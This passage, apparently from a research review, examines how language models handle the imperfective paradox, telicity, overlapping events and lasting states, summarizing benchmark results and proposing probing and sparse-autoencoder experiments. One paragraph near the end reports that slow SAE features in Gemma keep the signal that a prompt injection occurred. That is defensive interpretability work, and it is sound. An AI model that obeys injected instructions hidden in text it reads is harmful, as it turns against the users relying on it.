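The imperfective paradox is that "was running" entails "ran", but "was building a gazebo" doesn't entail "built a gazebo". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is a problem for theories of the progressive rather than a true paradox. The first formal proposal treated a past progressive sentence as true whenever the same sentence without the progressive was true over some past interval. That works for running, but it wrongly implies that everyone who was building a gazebo finished it.

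David Dowty's influential solution (1979) uses "inertia worlds", which are possible worlds that match the real one up to a given moment and then stay as similar to it as possible, with nothing interrupting the events under way. On his definition, Mary is drawing a circle during an interval if, in every inertia world, that interval is part of a longer one in which she draws a circle, and the longer one continues after the first has ended. Mary therefore has to finish the circle in the inertia worlds, but not in the real world, where someone may take away her pencil.

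Dowty explained why activities behave differently by assuming that an activity that fills an interval also fills any sufficiently large part of it. If Mary was pushing a cart from 2:00 to 2:05, then in every inertia world she pushes it for longer, say until 2:10, and so also from 2:00 to 2:05. The inertia worlds match the real world up to 2:05, so she pushed a cart in the real world too. If Mary was drawing a circle, the same argument shows that she drew, but not that she drew a circle, because part of a circle-drawing need not produce a circle.

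Frank Vlach objected to Dowty's definition with a case where a truck hits John as he crosses the street. Suppose the truck is a few centimetres away and can't stop in time. If inertia means the normal course of events, John doesn't reach the other side in any inertia world, so the definition makes "John was crossing the street" false, even though he clearly was crossing it. The objection depends on that reading of "inertia". Dowty described the notion only informally, so a more exact version might avoid the objection.

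In Terence Parsons's account, which does not use possible worlds, the simple past means that an event culminated, while the progressive means only that it was in development. *Modeling progress* (Nadathur and Bar-Asher Siegal, 2022) similarly treats culmination as the transition from a developing event to its result. This distinction is useful for interpretability because a model could have a unit for "in progress" without having a separate unit for "culminated".

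### Ma and Miyao's test

Ma and Miyao used 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs in two contexts each, which gave 400 items. A model had to judge whether a conclusion in the simple past followed from a premise in the past progressive.

| Condition | Premise | Conclusion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telic, open | The carpenter was building a gazebo | The carpenter built a gazebo | Unknown |
| Telic, interrupted | The same, but a storm wrecks the half-built frame | The carpenter built a gazebo | False |
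| Atelic, open | The athletes were running on the track | The athletes ran on the track | True |
| Atelic, interrupted | The same, "but it started to hail" | The athletes ran on the track | True |

The tests covered seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The basic prompt told the model to act as a strict logician and make no common-sense assumptions.

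On open telic items, six of the seven models wrongly answered "True" 94 to 100% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 53% of the time. All seven were almost always right on open atelic items, but this means little, because a model that answered "True" to everything would also be right.

Ma and Miyao call the error "teleological bias", a tendency to assume that goal-directed actions reach their goals. They also suggest that models follow a shallow rule, "if someone was V-ing, they V-ed", whatever the verb. The rule, unlike the bias, involves no assumption about goals, and a model that follows it should ignore interruptions.

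When an event was interrupted, Llama's share of "True" answers fell from 98% to 51% for telic events but only from 98% to 85% for activities. Llama therefore isn't just applying the shallow rule. The comparison is imperfect because a storm that destroys the frame is a more drastic interruption than hail. Interruption made almost no difference to Qwen's answers on telic items (53% and 55% "True").

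On interrupted telic items, the models answered "True" 46 to 75% of the time. This share is a better measure of how often they wrongly infer completion than their accuracy, which was only 3 to 47%. Accuracy makes the models look worse than they are because it counts "Unknown" as wrong, although "Unknown" is a reasonable answer, since the carpenter could have started again after the storm. Gemma was correct on 3% and answered "True" on 50%, so it presumably answered "Unknown" on most of the rest.

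### What people answer

The correct answers in this test come from semantic theory. Ma and Miyao had three native speakers rate the sentences for grammar, fluency and clarity, but didn't collect people's answers to the test itself. Pruś, Steedman and Lopez (2024), in *Human Temporal Inferences Go Beyond Aspectual Class*, had already found that people often disagree with the theory.

Native English speakers saw pairs such as "I was writing a novel" and "I wrote a novel", and judged whether the truth of the first necessarily means that the second is true. The 108 participants in the analysis answered with a slider from "No" to "Yes". Almost all the atelic phrases got a clear "Yes", as the theory predicts. Of the 30 telic phrases, which should get "No", only four did: "write a novel", "find a parking spot", "reach the summit" and "return home". The textbook example, "build a house", did not.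 Fourteen telic phrases leaned towards "Yes", and the other twelve divided the participants.

Pruś and colleagues attribute this to how easily people can imagine the action being interrupted. Many novels remain unfinished, but people who start eating a strawberry nearly always finish it. One participant reported considering how likely the person was to finish the action.

Assuming completion is therefore partly a human habit, and a model could learn it from ordinary text. But this doesn't fully justify the models' answers, because Ma and Miyao's prompt explicitly ruled out such assumptions, while the survey asked people to use their best judgement. To compare people and models fairly, researchers would have to give both the same items and instructions.

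Pruś and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, whose answers matched neither the theory nor the participants' answers. It favoured "No" for seven phrases, only two of which got a clear "No" from participants, and it strongly favoured "Yes" for "return home" and "reach the summit".

### Prompts that reduce the error

Ma and Miyao tried three other prompts. The first explained the rule with examples such as "was building" and "was running". The second asked the model to reason before answering, and the third asked it to list three ways the action could occur without the result. The table gives accuracy on the open items, with telic first and atelic second.

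| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2% / 98% | 47% / 97% | 6% / 100% |
| Rule explained | 36% / 99% | 89% / 72% | 60% / 88% |
| Reasoning first | 67% / 65% | 97% / 37% | 98% / 15% |
| Three interruptions | 97% / 0% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 0% |

With the last prompt, Llama and Gemma never answered "True" in any of the four conditions. They got the open telic items right because they had stopped accepting any conclusion. DeepSeek's 7B model, however, still answered "True" to every open telic item, even after being told to look for interruptions.

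Ma and Miyao conclude that models can't adjust their caution to the type of verb, but the prompts may partly explain the result. Nobody can have been running without having run, so asking for three cases where this happened suggests that the inference from "was running" to "ran" is invalid. The reasoning prompt includes the question "Was it completed?", which is just as misleading for an activity such as running. One model's reasoning described the athletes' running as "ongoing or at least not explicitly completed", which is true but irrelevant to whether they ran.

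A better summary is the share of "True" answers on open atelic items minus the share on open telic items. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that treats both types alike would score 0. Llama scored 0 with the basic prompt, 0.54 with the rule, 0.32 with reasoning and 0 with the three interruptions. Explaining the rule helped Llama distinguish the two types of event, while the prompt with the three interruptions made it reject everything.

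### Larger models

Ma and Miyao also gave the basic prompt to five sizes of Qwen2.5. The table shows accuracy.

| Parameters | Telic, open | Atelic, open | Telic, interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0% | 100% | 21% |
| 7 billion | 47% | 97% | 20% |
| 14 billion | 39% | 98% | 24% |
| 32 billion | 91% | 92% | 53% |
| 72 billion | 84% | 97% | 43% |

The 32B model mostly left open whether the gazebo was completed, but inferred that the athletes ran. It did this without any explanation of the rule, so the smaller models' errors don't come from a general limit of transformers or of training on text.

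Accuracy on open telic items fell from 7B to 14B and again from 32B to 72B, although Ma and Miyao describe the relationship with model size as monotonic. With 100 items per condition, these drops of 7 or 8 points could be due to chance. The jump between 14B and 32B is far too large to be chance, but five models from one family aren't enough to establish whether size or some other difference in training caused it.

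These English-language studies tested only models released in 2024 or earlier. The Qwen2.5 results give some reason to expect that the much stronger models of 2026 do better on open items, but confirming this would require testing them.

### Completion in stories

Readers usually see the progressive in a longer text, which may reveal how the event turned out. *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives* (de Langis, Park et al., 2025) used 16 short stories that linguists had written for experiments with people. The two versions of each story differed in whether one telic event was in the simple past or the past progressive. The researchers tested GPT-4o and six open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and used 30 variations of each prompt's wording and layout.

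In the first experiment, the models judged statements about the event's result as "True", "False", "Both" or "Can't Decide". The table compares their average accuracy with earlier results from people.

| Form in the story | Statement | Expected answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena downstairs | True | 88% | 88% |
| Lena ran down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | False | 89% | 93% |
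| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena downstairs | False | 35% | 61% |
| Lena was running down the stairs | Lena not downstairs | True | 18% | 71% |

Models and people gave similar answers for the simple past, but the progressive affected people's answers much more than the models'. The unusual use of the progressive in a story can't fully explain the models' errors, because their accuracy stayed low when the researchers removed the rest of the story.

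By Ma and Miyao's standard, whether Lena got downstairs would be "Unknown", whereas de Langis and colleagues expected the models to treat it as false. Both can be right, depending on the time in question. Lena is still on the stairs at the reference time, but she may well have reached the bottom by the end of the story, and a model could reasonably answer that she has if it is judging the statement at that point. Because the right answer depends on the time, comparing the models with people is more informative than the accuracy figures alone.

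Other experiments in the study suggest that the progressive does influence the models. In one story, Rob either "washed" or "was washing" the dishes, Alisha watered the plants and arranged flowers, and later there was a loud noise. When the researchers asked what caused the noise, models mentioned the dishes more often if Rob "was washing" them, as people do. Most models still did so less often than people, although the larger ones came closer. A model can therefore use the difference between the two forms for one kind of inference and mostly ignore it for another.

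A word-completion task tested whether the event remained prominent by measuring how often models completed a partial word with a word from the sentence describing the event. Just after the event, their responses roughly followed the human pattern. By the end of the story, they chose that word about a third less often, and the difference between the verb forms had shrunk. In people, this task measures working memory, but a transformer can attend directly to the earlier sentence, so the models' results may reflect something other than working memory.

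*CoRE* (Vallurupalli and Ferraro, 2025) tested whether six models took an outcome in the progressive to imply the same outcome in the simple past, with and without a story. With the story, GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 0.37 to 0.69 for "True" and from 0.50 to 0.64 for "False". No model scored above 0.15 for "Unsure", the correct answer for an open telic event.

But this is a weak test of the paradox, because the correct answers depended on what happened in the story. Also, the inference in the main example, from "Sam was sleeping well" to "Sam slept well", should be valid because sleeping is an activity.

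### Whether models encode the distinction but fail to use it

Ma and Miyao argue that models represent the difference between "was building" and "built", but that strong expectations about success override this difference when the models answer. To test this, Ma and Miyao measured the cosine similarity between BERT-base's vectors for the two forms and compared the results with the seven models' error rates for four classes of telic verb.

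Ma and Miyao found that verb classes whose two forms were more similar tended to cause fewer errors. If the errors came from confusing the forms, these classes should have caused more. Verbs of motion to a goal, such as "cross", had a median similarity of about 0.78 and the lowest error rate, while verbs of creation, such as "build", had a median of about 0.75 and a higher error rate. Across the four classes, the correlation between similarity and error was −0.93.

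This evidence is thin. BERT-base wasn't one of the seven models. The correlation was calculated from only four points, and its p-value is 0.07, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time. The motion class has only eight verbs, and two of them, "catch" and "locate", don't obviously describe motion to a goal.

Cosine similarity also doesn't measure whether a model infers that an event was completed. "Was building" and "built" contain different words, so any model will give them somewhat different vectors. Klerings and colleagues could identify aspect in Llama even before the first layer had processed the input. A model could represent the two forms differently and still represent both events as completed.

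The prompt that explained the rule gives better evidence that Llama had some information about telicity that it wasn't using with the basic prompt. The explanation named only a few verbs, yet it helped Llama treat many other telic and atelic verbs differently. This doesn't show whether Llama represented the carpenter's gazebo as unfinished, finished or uncertain.

Researchers could settle whether the tested models infer completion by training a probe on sentences that state the outcome, such as "He was building a gazebo and completed it on Sunday" and "He was building a gazebo but gave up on Sunday". Both contain the same progressive verb, so the probe couldn't rely on the verb's form to tell them apart. The endings would need varied wording, or the probe might learn only to detect the word "completed".

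The researchers would then apply the probe to the model's activation for "He was building a gazebo", just before the model answers. If the activation lies between the completed and abandoned cases but the model still answers "True", Ma and Miyao are right that the model represents the outcome as open but doesn't use this information. If the activation lies among the completed cases, the mistake is already in the representation. Changing the activation along the probe's direction could test whether the model's answer depends on that direction. Ideally, this would change "True" to "Unknown" for the gazebo without changing the answer for the runners.

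### Telicity and tense

To infer correctly whether an event was completed, a model has to use both the event's telicity and the verb form of the sentence. According to Friedrich and colleagues, BERT-type models do well on existing telicity data sets, and larger models do better. But it was unclear whether the models had learned about endpoints or about something correlated with them, and they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

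Tense is one likely shortcut for predicting telicity. *Modeling the Developmental Shift in Telicity Acquisition* (Xia, Kordjamshidi and Ke, 2026) cites studies in which young children mostly use the past tense with telic verbs ("broke", "made") and "-ing" with atelic ones ("riding", "laughing"). If a training set has the same pattern, a classifier can predict telicity from the verb's form. According to Ma and Miyao, the transformers tested in *About Time* relied heavily on tense and word order.

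The classifier in Kober, Stone and colleagues (2020), *Aspectuality Across Genre*, could have used this shortcut too. It added a verb's fixed word vector to those of nearby words, and "look", "looked" and "looking" each had their own vector. A control for this would include every phrase in both the simple past and the past progressive, so that "ate an apple" and "was eating an apple" are both labelled telic, and "pushed a cart" and "was pushing a cart" are both labelled atelic.

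Models can also use the verb itself as a shortcut. Kober and colleagues noticed this in a data set that distinguishes states from events, where only about 900 of the 4,500 verbs occurred with both labels. A classifier that saw only the verb had F1 scores of 84 for states and 87 for events, but these fell to 44 and 62 when the researchers used only verbs with a roughly even mix of labels.

Xia and colleagues used GPT-2's predictions to measure telicity. They made two versions of each sentence, one ending with "in an hour", which suits telic events, and one ending with "for an hour". They then compared the total surprisal of the two versions, which is higher for less likely words. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the original sentence adds the same amount to both totals, and any difference comes from the added phrase. If the surprisal after "He ate the apple" is 18 bits for "for an hour"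 and 12 bits for "in an hour", the difference is 6 bits. Dividing by the seven tokens in the extended sentence gives a score of about 0.86, and a positive score means telic.

They used this method to label children's speech and adults' speech to children, then trained simple classifiers to predict the labels from grammatical features. For children's speech, the classifier was 100% accurate and relied only on whether a word such as "a" or "the" followed the verb. For adults' speech, it was 93% accurate and relied more on the type of verb.

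The perfect score may only reflect how simple children's sentences are. It could also mean that GPT-2 bases its preference on "a" and "the" in such sentences. If so, a telicity probe trained on these labels might detect only those words. Testing "She pushed a cart", which is atelic despite containing "a", and "She arrived", which is telic without either word, would reveal this.

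## Events that overlap and states that last through a passage

Tense and aspect can describe a single event. "She was cooking" is past and ongoing whether or not anything else happened. Simultaneity is a relation between two events, so a unit that represents it would have to combine information about both, which usually comes from different parts of the text.

### How two events can lie in time

James Allen's interval algebra (1983) treats each event as an interval with a start and an end. As *PAA* (2026) sets out, each of Allen's relations between two events corresponds to one ordering of their starts and ends. In the examples below, X is the rain and Y is a football match.

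| Relation of X to Y | Example |
|---|---|
| Before | The rain stopped an hour before kick-off |
| Meets | The rain stopped exactly at kick-off |
| Overlaps | The rain began before kick-off and stopped at half-time |
| Starts | The rain began at kick-off and stopped at half-time |
| During | The rain began after kick-off and stopped before half-time |
| Finishes | The rain began at half-time and stopped at the final whistle |
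| Equal | The rain began at kick-off and stopped at the final whistle |

All of these except "equal" have a converse with X and Y swapped, which makes thirteen relations. Allen's "overlaps" is narrower than the everyday word. The rain and the match share some time in nine of the thirteen relations, all except "before", "meets" and their converses. Hans Kamp's event structures, which *Role of temporal inference in the recognition of textual inference* (2013) describes, use only precedence and overlap, where events overlap if they share any time. Below, "overlap" has this broad meaning, and "partial overlap" refers to Allen's relation.

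"While she was cooking, he called" places the call during the cooking. According to *A Principled Framework for Constructing Natural Language Interfaces To Temporal Databases*, a "while" clause like this one refers to the whole period during which its situation holds, and a momentary event in the main clause must fall inside that period. The situation doesn't have to reach its endpoint, even with a simple past verb, as in "While she cooked dinner, he called". If the main clause describes a longer activity, as in "While she was cooking, he was singing", the two only have to share some time, and any of the nine relations is possible.

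"When she cooked, he called" is less specific. He may have called during the cooking, just after it, or every time she cooked. *Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models* (2025) describes "when" as the more general conjunction and says that with two telic actions it can emphasize that both finish at the same moment. "Meanwhile" refers to the period described in the previous sentence. In "She cooked dinner. Meanwhile, he called a friend", the events overlap although neither verb is progressive.

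### Separating overlap from "-ing" and "while"

In "While she was cooking, he called", the progressive describes the longer background event, as it often does in stories. Overlap, "-ing" and "while" therefore tend to occur together, and a unit that responds to any one of them would be active on this sentence. These eight sentences vary all three independently.

| Sentence | Events overlap | Progressive | "While" |
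|---|---|---|---|
| While she was cooking, he called | yes | yes | yes |
| While she cooked, he called | yes | no | yes |
| She was cooking when he called | yes | yes | no |
| As she cooked, he called | yes | no | no |
| While she was cooking at noon, he was cooking at midnight | no | yes | yes |
| While she cooked at noon, he cooked at midnight | no | no | yes |
| She was cooking at noon, and he called the next day | no | yes | no |
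| She cooked, and then he called | no | no | no |

In the two sentences about noon and midnight, "while" marks a contrast. A unit that represents overlap should be active on the first four sentences and inactive on the rest. A stricter test compares "She cooked from five to six. He called at half past five" with the same text ending in "half past six". Only the time of the call changes, so grammar can't explain a difference in activation.

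What an activation can represent depends on its position in the sentence. In "She was cooking when he called", a left-to-right model reaches "cooking" before the call is mentioned, so a unit active at that word can't represent overlap with the call, though it could represent an ongoing event or an expectation that something will interrupt it. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023) reports that people find "while you are cooking, the doorbell rings" easier than the reverse order, because the first word already signals simultaneity. This order also suits experiments on language models, since the vector at "rings" can contain information about both events.

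Existing labels for temporal relations are often unsuitable for training an overlap probe. As *Extracting Temporal Event Relation with Syntax-guided Graph Transformer* (2021) describes, the TB-Dense data set has labels for one event including another, but the larger MATRES data set has only "before", "after", "simultaneous" and "vague". MATRES also compares only the events' starting points, so the cooking comes "before" the call in both "While she was cooking, he called" and "She cooked, and then he called". The annotation guidelines in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) also order events by which started first, and reserve "simultaneous" for events that start together. A probe trained on such labels would learn which event started first, and could score perfectly without detecting overlap.

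Researchers could also use the conjunctions as labels. *Learning Sentence-internal Temporal Relations* (2011) gave statistical models a main clause and a subordinate clause and had them identify the temporal marker that connected the two. Hiding "while" in this way would prevent a probe from just detecting the word, but researchers would still have to balance the progressive across the labels.

### What experiments on event order show

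No published study seems to have trained a probe to detect whether narrated events overlap, or intervened on a unit that represents this overlap. The closest mechanistic experiments are about the order of events.

*On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) used pairs of recordings with the same two sounds in opposite orders. The prompt was a question about whether one sound came before or after the other. The researchers ran the model on one recording but replaced the activations at some of the prompt's tokens with those from the other recording. Replacing activations at the sounds' names in the intermediate layers shifted the probabilities of "before" and "after", but replacing them at the words "before or after" had almost no effect. The model seems to attach information about when a sound occurred to that sound's name. The experiment can't show what the model attaches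 when sounds overlap, such as when a dog barks during a rainstorm, because one sound always came first.

In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) found a mechanism for order in long texts. They gave two Llama 3.1 models the whole of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, then asked which of two 50-word passages had appeared earlier. Using a list of random nouns, they found a direction in each attention head's output that tracked position in the text. One head stood out in each model. Removing its direction at the two passages lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%, to near chance, and amplifying it by a factor of 1.75 raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 9%.

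This is good causal evidence, but it concerns where a passage stands in the text, not when its events happened. Performance hardly changed when Pink and colleagues broke the link between text order and story order by shuffling the novel in blocks of four sentences. The two orders often differ in ordinary writing too. *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* (2023) reports that only 56% of 3,333 annotated event pairs appeared in the text in the order they happened. If a detective describes an early murder near the end of a novel, this head would presumably track the late position of the description.

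Models' answers suggest that some kinds of overlap are much harder for them than others. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked five models for the Allen relation between every pair of events in 360 narratives. The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had F1 scores of 0.65 for "before", 0.56 for "after" and about 0.4 for "during" and its converse. No model scored above 0.07 for partial overlap in either direction.

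The scores understate what the models can do, because unanswered pairs counted as errors and DeepSeek left 40% of pairs without a usable answer, mostly because of formatting mistakes. That should lower the scores for all relations, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between "during" and partial overlap. Partial overlap made up only 2.5% of pairs, which makes a high F1 score harder to reach. English may also contribute to the gap, because "while" with a progressive often marks one event as falling inside another, but no common conjunction means "started before it and ended in the middle of it". A model has to infer partial overlap from the starts and ends of both events.

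Some features don't represent relations between events, even though their names suggest they do. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, found SAE features in three models that were more active on more story-like texts, and assigned 22 to 34% of them to "event sequencing". This category is based on ratings of how clearly and coherently a text presents its events, so a story about two simultaneous events could score as high as one about two successive events.

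### Keeping a state available

If a story contains "Anna opened the door", the door stays open until something closes it, even if the next ten sentences are about something else. A model needs access to this fact when the door matters again. It could carry the fact forward in the vector at every later token, or leave it at the earlier tokens and use attention to retrieve it. In the second case, the vectors in between may contain nothing about the door, so the model may still have the information even if no feature representing it lasts through the passage.

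Models carry forward some information about how long a state has lasted. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, created documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. They trained linear probes on the vector at the end of each sentence to predict how many sentences had passed since the last switch. Across ten models, the probes were 84 to 96% accurate for language and 40 to 53% accurate for topic, compared with 33% for guessing.

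The researchers then removed the plane that best separated the values of the language count and retrained the probes. This reduced the above-chance signal for language by 84% but the signal for topic by only 3%, so the models store the two counts largely separately. But moving the activations from one language count to another had no consistent effect of its own on how likely the models were to continue in English or German. The "concurrent temporal variables" in the title are these two counts of sentences, not events that overlap in a story.

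### Why an ordinary sparse autoencoder can miss a lasting state

An ordinary SAE encodes the vector at each token separately. At a later token, it can detect that the door is open if the model has carried that information there, but its training doesn't encourage it to use the same feature from one token to the next. Suppose each vector contains 30 pieces of information and the SAE can use only 20 features per token. It will leave out the 10 pieces that matter least for rebuilding that vector, and these can differ from token to token. The SAE could then pick up a weak but steady signal for the open door at some tokens and miss it at others, even though the model represents it throughout.

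In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe a hidden assumption in the usual training objective. The objective adds up a separate penalty for each token, which is equivalent to assuming that the features at different tokens are independent. Activations are far from independent, however. In the models they examined, the vectors of the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current one.

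Their alternative splits each vector into a predictable part, which attention computes from earlier tokens, and a novel part, which a standard SAE encodes. To compare the methods on Gemma-2-2B, they divided the model's activations into slowly and quickly changing components. The table shows how similar each method's output was to these components, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Output | Slow component | Fast component |
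|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary SAEs | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Ordinary SAEs therefore capture some slowly changing information, but much less than the predictable part does. Lubana and colleagues also tested 50 synthetic stories with clear boundaries between events. The predictable part was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between tokens from different events. Here an "event" is a continuous stretch of text. If a story alternated between Anna cooking and Ben driving home, the method would probably show a boundary at every switch, even though both events continue throughout.

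### Features that change slowly

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the ordinary architecture and change the training. They reserve 20% of the features as "high-level" and add a loss that is low when these features resemble those at the previous token more than those in other texts. Let *z* be the high-level features at one token, *z′* those at the token before it, and *s* the cosine similarity. The main part of the loss is

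−log [ exp *s*(*z*, *z′*) / Σ exp *s*(*z*, *z′ⱼ*) ]

where the sum covers the matching token and tokens from the other texts in the batch. With one other text, a similarity of 0.9 to the previous token and 0.1 to the other text gives a loss of 0.37. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss is 0.69. The comparison with other texts is important because otherwise the features could satisfy the loss by never changing.

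On Gemma-2-2B, the high-level features changed less abruptly than the others (0.10 against 0.15 on a measure of the largest jump between neighbouring tokens). The reconstruction was about as good as an ordinary SAE's. Probes on the features got better at identifying a text's subject and which passage a token came from, with little or no loss for parts of speech. Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated texts and noticed that some features stayed active after their text ended.

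In that method, the researchers decide in advance how many features should be slow. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, instead let each feature learn its own rate. A feature has a new activation *a* at each token and a state *h* that carries over:

*h*(now) = λ *h*(previous token) + (1 − λ) *a*(now)

The SAE rebuilds the model's vector from the states and learns a value of λ between 0 and 0.999 for each feature. Suppose a feature activates once, with strength 10, at the word "open". With λ = 0.5, its state is 5 at that token and about 0.005 ten tokens later. With λ = 0.99, the state starts at 0.1 but takes about 69 tokens to halve.

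Most features became fast during training. The slowest 1% were especially informative about the subject of a text, and a probe that used them did nearly as well as one whose features the researchers had selected using subject labels. Slow features were also harder to describe from the passages where they were most active. In Gemma-2-2B, automatic explanations scored 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones, so a site that labels features this way may describe lasting states less accurately than it describes single words.

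The result closest to the open-door example comes from a test on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Luo and colleagues trained probes at the end of the suspicious text and applied them up to 350 tokens later. Probes on the fast features and ordinary SAEs fell towards chance, while probes on the slow features kept more of the signal. Pushing Gemma's activations along the slow features' directions also had the largest and most consistent effect on its answer when asked whether an injection had occurred. However, the test can't show whether these features would change when a state ends, as when an open door closes, because the fact that an injection has occurred remains true for the rest of the text.

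The equation suggests that they would fade slowly. Activations are never negative, so a state keeps at least a fraction λ of its value at each token. With λ = 0.99, a feature for "the door is open" would keep at least about half its value 69 tokens after "Ben closed the door". The SAE could compensate by activating another feature for the closed door, but reading the first feature alone would be misleading.

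### Token order and story time

In all three papers, "temporal" refers to the order of tokens in a text, not to the time of the events the text describes. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) also uses the word this way, and its "time-delayed" relations connect features up to 20 tokens apart.

A slowly changing feature therefore need not represent anything ongoing. A history of the Napoleonic Wars could keep a feature for war active for pages, although every event in it is over. A long-lasting state can also be described in only seven words, as in "The door stood open for ten years." None of the three papers tested whether a feature follows a narrated state until it ends.

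Such a test could begin with "Anna opened the door and left it open" or "Anna opened the door and then closed it", followed by the same few sentences about Anna making tea. A unit that represents the open door should stay active through the tea sentences only in the first version, and switch off if the text continues with "Ben closed the door". Adding "a minute later" or "ten years later" before the tea sentences would change the story time but barely change the number of tokens. A unit whose activation depends only on the number of tokens since "open" is tracking distance in the text.

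## Probing experiments that separate tense, aspect and the word itself

A probe can seem to detect tense, aspect or continuation when it has only learned to detect a word that often accompanies that feature. Whether this happens depends largely on the sentences the researcher chooses.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 sentences in the perfect and 100 in the progressive, and "already" occurs in 90 of the perfect sentences and 10 of the progressive ones. A classifier that labels a sentence "perfect" if it contains "already" and "progressive" otherwise is 90% accurate. If "already" occurs in 50 sentences of each kind, the same classifier is 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing.

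Careful researchers balance the test sentences to find out whether a probe relied on "already", and balance the training sentences to find out whether the activations contain anything else that indicates aspect.

Even when the sentences are balanced, the model's vectors for "She was already leaving" may resemble those for completed events if "already" mostly accompanied completed events in the model's training text. To measure this, a researcher can train a probe on sentences without adverbs, then compare its output for "She was leaving" and "She was already leaving". The probe wasn't trained on "already", so any consistent difference comes from how the model represents the sentence.

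### A crossed design and its gaps

In a crossed design, tense, aspect and adverb vary independently, so that none of them predicts another.

| | No adverb | "Already" | "Still" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past progressive | She was leaving | She was already leaving | She was still leaving |
| Past perfect | She had left | She had already left | – |
| Present progressive | She is leaving | She is already leaving | She is still leaving |
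| Present perfect | She has left | She has already left | – |

The first two columns form a complete design with eight cells. Using the same 50 verbs in every cell gives 400 sentences in which neither the tense, the verb nor "already" predicts the aspect.

"Still" can be used in both tenses but not both aspects, since "She had still left" isn't normal English. If the researcher leaves out "still" with the past and present perfect, every sentence with "still" is progressive, and a probe can use the word as a shortcut to identify aspect.

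Negation solves this, since "She still hadn't left" and "She still wasn't leaving" are both normal. The researcher also needs "She hadn't left" and "She wasn't leaving", so that negation doesn't predict "still". Adding the present-tense versions of these four sentences completes a second eight-cell design. "Already" doesn't fit well in this design, because its usual negative counterpart is "not yet".

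The negative sentences also help separate the perfect form from completion. "She had left" and "She hadn't left" are both perfect in form, but the departure happened only in the first. A unit for the perfect should be active on both, and a unit for completed events only on the first.

The adverb "probably" fits every cell of the table and is unrelated to phases, so adding it tests whether an effect of "already" comes merely from having an extra word before the verb. "She was still gone" combines "still" with a completed departure without using the perfect.

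The design also allows a test without a probe. The researcher subtracts the vector for "She is leaving" from the vector for "She was leaving", and the vector for "She has left" from the vector for "She had left". If the model represents tense separately from aspect, the two differences should be similar. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) found this kind of regularity in sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Replacing one subject with another changed ModernBERT's sentence vectors in nearly the same way each time, with an average cosine of 0.89 between the differences. All the sentences contained "will", so the paper didn't test tense.

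No published study appears to have probed a model with the full crossed design. A few hundred sentences may be enough, since *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) argues that probing data should be a collection of specific test cases, unlike the abundant data that ordinary classifiers need.

### Verbs, endings and adverbs that are new to the probe

A probe can memorise that "leaving" is progressive and "left" is perfect. Training it on 40 of 50 verbs and testing it on the other 10 prevents this. But the new verbs can have the same endings, so a probe that has learned "-ing" will still succeed on them.

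Irregular verbs help test whether a probe detects tense or just a word ending. A probe trained on "walked" and "opened" can't rely on "-ed" to recognise "held" or "went" as past. Irregular verbs don't help with the progressive, because every English progressive contains "-ing". Researchers instead need sentences that contain "-ing" but no progressive verb, such as "Leaving was difficult", and sentences that describe something ongoing without "-ing", such as "She was in the middle of lunch". For the perfect, they can use "She had a car", which contains "had" but isn't in the perfect.

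The researcher can also hold out an adverb, for example by training the probe on sentences with "already" or no adverb and testing it on sentences with "probably". If accuracy falls, the probe depended on the adverbs in its training set or on the exact distance between the auxiliary and the verb.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, make the test items harder than the training items. For aspect, this could mean training on "She was leaving" and testing on "She was, as far as anyone knew, leaving". A probe that has learned only to recognise "was" directly before an "-ing" verb would fail.

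### Reading the activation before the verb

In "By the time I arrived, she had left", a left-to-right model computes the vector at "she" before it processes "had left", so a probe that predicts the perfect from that vector can't be using the form of either word.

If a probe identifies the tense or aspect of a verb it hasn't seen, it must be using the model's prediction of that verb, or the words that lead to that prediction. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) analyses probes that receive only a word's context, not the word itself. They can work because the context makes some words more likely than others. After "traveled to", for instance, most of the likely next words are places, so a probe can predict "location" without access to "Jordan". Similarly, "By the time I arrived, she" makes "had left" likely, so a probe can predict a completed event without access to the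 verb.

Success at this position therefore suggests that the model predicts a perfect. It doesn't show that the model represents the departure as completed once it has processed "had left". The experiment also needs to vary the opening words, because otherwise the probe may only detect "By the time".

A probe applied after the verb, for example at the full stop, may still rely on the words themselves. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, raise the possibility that probes succeed by using information about nearby words. The vector at the full stop in "She was leaving." could contain traces of "was" and "-ing", and a probe could combine these even if the model never does.

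### What the layers add to the words

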